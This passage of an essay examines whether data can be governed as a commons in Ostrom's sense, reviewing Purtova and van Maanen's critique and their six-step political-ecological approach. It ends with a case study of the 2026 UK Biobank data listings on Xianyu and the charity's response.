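In a 2021 note, two years after the commentary, Purtova asked whether data could be a commons in Ostrom's sense, pointing out that one person's enjoyment of data "does not lead to its deterioration or depletion". A year later, Purtova and van Maanen found much of the writing on data commons unconvincing. They kept the commons framework, but used it for protecting something larger than data.

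### Copying uses nothing up

When a university copies a hospital's records, the hospital still has all of them. Keeping people away from data is also fairly easy, because even data in "the cloud" sits on somebody's hardware. Facebook generally gives outsiders access to its users' data only if they pay. Purtova and van Maanen therefore class data, in most cases, as a club good, like a toll road.

Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, answer Purtova's note directly. They agree that copying leaves the original intact, but argue that people can still use data unsustainably. Misuse reduces people's trust in digital systems, and when a dominant company exploits data, others have less to gain from it. They count such losses as a form of subtractability, so they consider data a common-pool resource by nature.

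None of this, however, depletes the data. If two drug companies hold identical records and find the same promising compound, only one can patent it. The other may have lost a fortune, but its records are as useful as before. Purtova and van Maanen make a similar objection about trust and privacy, which misuse damages without making the data any worse. And if outsiders cannot find data because a large company is hoarding it, this shows only that the company can exclude them effectively.

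Madison (2020), in *Tools for Data Governance*, also accepts that data does not run out, and concludes that Ostrom's guidelines have "no direct or obvious utility" for it. He defines a commons by how people govern it, so any group that manages the sharing of a resource has one, whatever the resource's physical properties. This definition keeps the term "commons" but loses most of Ostrom's guidance. Madison and his colleagues offer researchers a set of questions for describing such groups, but Purtova and van Maanen object that the questions do not indicate when people should govern data collectively, or for what purpose. For example, a cartel that pooled its customers' data under rules every member had agreed to would have a commons by Madison's definition.

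Purtova and van Maanen propose treating data as one part of a larger resource. The same records can be a club good for one purpose and part of a common-pool resource for another. If a hospital will not share its records because sharing costs money, the club-good analysis is the useful one, and a possible remedy is to cover the hospital's costs. If patients might stop confiding in their doctors, the resource to protect is trust in medicine, and the records matter because their use affects that trust. Purtova and van Maanen compare considering the data alone to calling a fish on a market stall a private good without asking how it was caught or whether its species is endangered.

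Trust fits the definition of a common-pool resource better than data does. A scandal at one company makes people warier of others, and an honest hospital cannot stop a dishonest app from profiting from people's general willingness to share their data. But trust is much harder to measure than fish stocks, so its users may not notice that they are depleting it.

The change of resource matters because Purtova and van Maanen's main conclusion is that governance designed around data as an economic good can only supply more or better data. The classification of goods is about supply, so anyone who wants privacy or justice has to name that as the good. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, since a rule that keeps insurers out of a data pool protects people whatever the rule was meant to do. But the size of a pool is easy to measure, and its managers could mistake growth for success.

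### Who belongs, and how far their rules reach

The larger a resource is, the harder it is to decide who should govern it. Villagers know who grazes animals on their pasture, but nobody could list everyone who uses a society's trust. Purtova had also already conceded in 2017 that groups created by algorithms cannot make decisions for themselves.

This objection is more serious for some communities than for others. *Data commons* distinguishes "thin" communities, whose members share a practical problem, from "thick" ones, whose members also share a language, beliefs or a history. Businesses that want access to the same data from cars are a thin community, while Indigenous peoples who claim authority over data about themselves are a thick one. Indigenous peoples do not need an analyst to tell them who belongs, so the objection is much weaker in their case than in that of the residents in the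 diabetes example, who may not know that an insurer has grouped them.

In a 2022 article that Purtova and van Maanen review, Janis Wong, Tristan Henderson and Kirstie Ball propose a way for people who are not already a community to decide together. They observe that most data commons have put sharing and reuse ahead of data protection, and they design one that puts protection first. It works like a consensus conference, in which the people the data is about discuss its use with experts, policymakers and other citizens. Members can then make better-informed choices about how to protect their data, instead of each facing a consent form alone.

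Wong and her colleagues borrow Ostrom's principles without showing that data, or anything connected with it, is a common-pool resource. Purtova and van Maanen criticise this but still value the proposal because it aims to protect people rather than supply data. Whom it protects depends on who is invited to take part. A conference of app users alone, for example, could overlook neighbours whom an insurer will judge by the users' data.

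Data also crosses borders. States govern global commons such as the oceans and outer space by treaty, but Purtova and van Maanen note that treaties often use very general language to accommodate difficult compromises and are then weakly enforced. Managing data locally does not solve the problem either, because a local cooperative still depends on platforms, infrastructure and laws it does not control.

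Data might be governed by something between a village commons and a treaty. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, point to the European Health Data Space, which the EU adopted in February 2025 and is still phasing in. Public bodies will issue permits for research on health records, and researchers will work on the records in secure computing environments, across borders if necessary. The system is backed by law, but it is more public regulation than self-government, so it is better evidence that rules for data can work on a large scale than that a commons can.

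### Which values, and whose job?

Ostrom's framework explains how a community can sustain a resource, but the community must decide which resource to sustain and why. Purtova and van Maanen consider this a serious gap. The four organisations that sell disease rates to an insurer, for example, could run their pool perfectly by their own rules, whatever its purpose. A defender could reply that choosing the resource already expresses a value, since calling scientific knowledge a commons implies that poorer libraries should have access to it. That is true, but it doesn't help a community whose members disagree about the choice.

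Collective schemes may also end up doing work that governments ought to do. Many studies in Ostrom's tradition come from the United States, where, Purtova and van Maanen argue, nobody will act if communities do not. In Europe, environmental law covers what Californian water producers had to organise for themselves. Purtova and van Maanen think public authorities are responsible for guaranteeing fundamental rights and correcting market failures, and that citizens' data cooperatives should not become "bandaids" for failed regulation.

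The contrast is slightly overstated, because the Californian producers also relied on courts and a legislature. Even so, anyone who proposes a data cooperative should be able to explain why a regulator could not do the job equally well.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues propose a "public data commons", in which public bodies would look after pooled data from citizens and companies, set the rules, and give the various parties a way to take part. The law could require companies to contribute, as a French law of 2016 already does for some data of public interest. This addresses the worry that volunteers are standing in for the state, but it does not guarantee that the state will be a careful custodian. In one of their own examples of failed governance, a public hospital trust gave DeepMind Health details about 1.6 million patients.

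The language of the commons could also make an objectionable practice seem respectable, which Purtova and van Maanen call "commonswashing". If a firm that tracks people across the web set up an elected users' council, its users would help govern the tracking, but the firm would still be tracking them. A good test of such a council, as of a company's ethics board, is whether it can stop the firm from doing something.

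### The political-ecological approach

Purtova and van Maanen end with an alternative of their own. They call it ecological because it looks at how the parts of a system depend on one another, and political because someone has to choose what the system is for. It has six steps:

1. Name the value at stake, such as privacy, innovation or scientific knowledge. This becomes the resource.
2. Define what would count as using it sustainably.
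3. Acknowledge that these choices are political, since they settle what deserves protection, for whom and on what conditions.
4. Respond when the people whom the choices affect discuss or contest them.
5. Map everything the resource depends on, including people, technologies and institutions, and watch for changes in technology that alter the map.
6. Design rules for that whole system, in which data may or may not play a part.

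The approach keeps the commons idea of a resource as a system that people can use sustainably or ruin. It drops Ostrom's neutrality about values and the need to prove that the resource is a common-pool resource. It also drops the presumption that users should govern the resource, so the sixth step could lead to a cooperative, a statute or both.

Purtova and van Maanen present the six steps as a sketch that could guide any kind of governance, but this generality has drawbacks. Unlike Ostrom's principles, the steps offer no advice on monitoring or penalties, and they lack a comparable record of case studies. A group could use the steps to decide what to protect, then consult Ostrom's principles for ideas about how to protect it.

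### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers for researchers around the world. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told the charity that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings. According to UK Biobank (2026), whose Oversight Committee investigated, the data contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers, and probably nobody bought it.

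The charity's checks before granting access were fairly thorough. An institution had to show a record of health research and sign a contract that forbade it to pass the data on. Staff looked into each researcher's background and reviewed each project. But for two of the three listings, the hospital concerned said that the person responsible was not registered on its project. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee, and each had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify this.

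The review of applications also did not control what left the system. Since 2024 most researchers had worked on UK Biobank's online platform, which stopped them from downloading the original files but let them export their results. Nobody checked whether a file of "results" contained individual participants' records, and UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the data and exported it as results. UK Biobank's policy promised "safe outputs". The campaign group medConfidential points out in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that the charity took this to mean reviewing researchers' publications, whereas the official definition requires someone to screen and approve the outputs. Inoue and Viberg Johansson conclude that review before access could not have prevented the incident by itself, and call for oversight that continues for as long as researchers hold the data.

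The case also suggests that misuse depletes people's willingness to share data more than the data itself. On the day of the tip-off, Rocher and Morley (2026) warned in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that earlier leaks were already undermining people's willingness to share health data. Yet by 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, so the data was almost as complete as before.

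Researchers lost much more, because on 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some worried about missing thesis deadlines. As in a fishery, misuse by a few people had left less for everyone else, but the shortage was of permission to use the data. This supports Purtova and van Maanen's view that the resource worth protecting is larger than the data itself.

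Taylor and Purtova's claim that it is easy to exclude people from data holds up less well. It is easy while one organisation holds the data, but becomes much harder with every copy. UK Biobank could close its own platform in a morning, but before 2024 it had let about 1,500 institutions download copies, and about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted theirs.

Some of Ostrom's principles would probably have helped. A researcher told the charity about the listings, which its own monitoring had missed. Eleven days later, a second researcher reported a suspicious training website. Researchers have a reason to watch one another because they all lose if the platform closes. A commons would give them a recognised and safe way to report what they see.

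Better-designed penalties might have dealt with the undeleted copies. UK Biobank can suspend an institution's access, but this is a weak deterrent once the institution's project is over. A deposit refunded on proof of deletion might have worked better.

A quick way to settle disputes would have mattered to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital told the charity that the data on offer was not the data it had received, and analysts traced the data on offer to another hospital's project. But a screenshot in the listing matched Chao-Yang's records, and nobody could explain why. The ban on the hospital was still in place in June.

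No agreement among users could have solved other parts of the problem. Someone had to build and pay for a system to check outputs. UK Biobank estimated that checking them by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it did not expect an automated system until 2027. NHS England, a public body, had already made such checks a condition of supplying family doctors' records. Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. The UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2026) promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies, and in July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out expectations about access to genomic data. Purtova and van Maanen seem right here to insist on the role of the state.

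Better security does less to settle the question of values. UK Biobank stresses that it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher replies that two data points can be enough to identify someone in leaked records. But participants may care about more than identification. After earlier press reports that researchers in China were using the resource, 166 people withdrew, slightly more than had withdrawn by 22 May over the attempted sale. Some may have feared a leak, and others presumably objected to the use itself, which an output check would not prevent.

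In November, UK Biobank was planning to reopen in stages, with fuller vetting of researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and stronger penalties, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a session for researchers on 16 December about what they can export from the new platform. Ostrom's list includes monitoring, penalties and a say for the people affected by the rules. UK Biobank has moved less on giving participants a say. It refers some applications to a Participant Advisory Group for comment, but none of the Oversight Committee's nine recommendations gives participants a vote on who may use the data, or for what.
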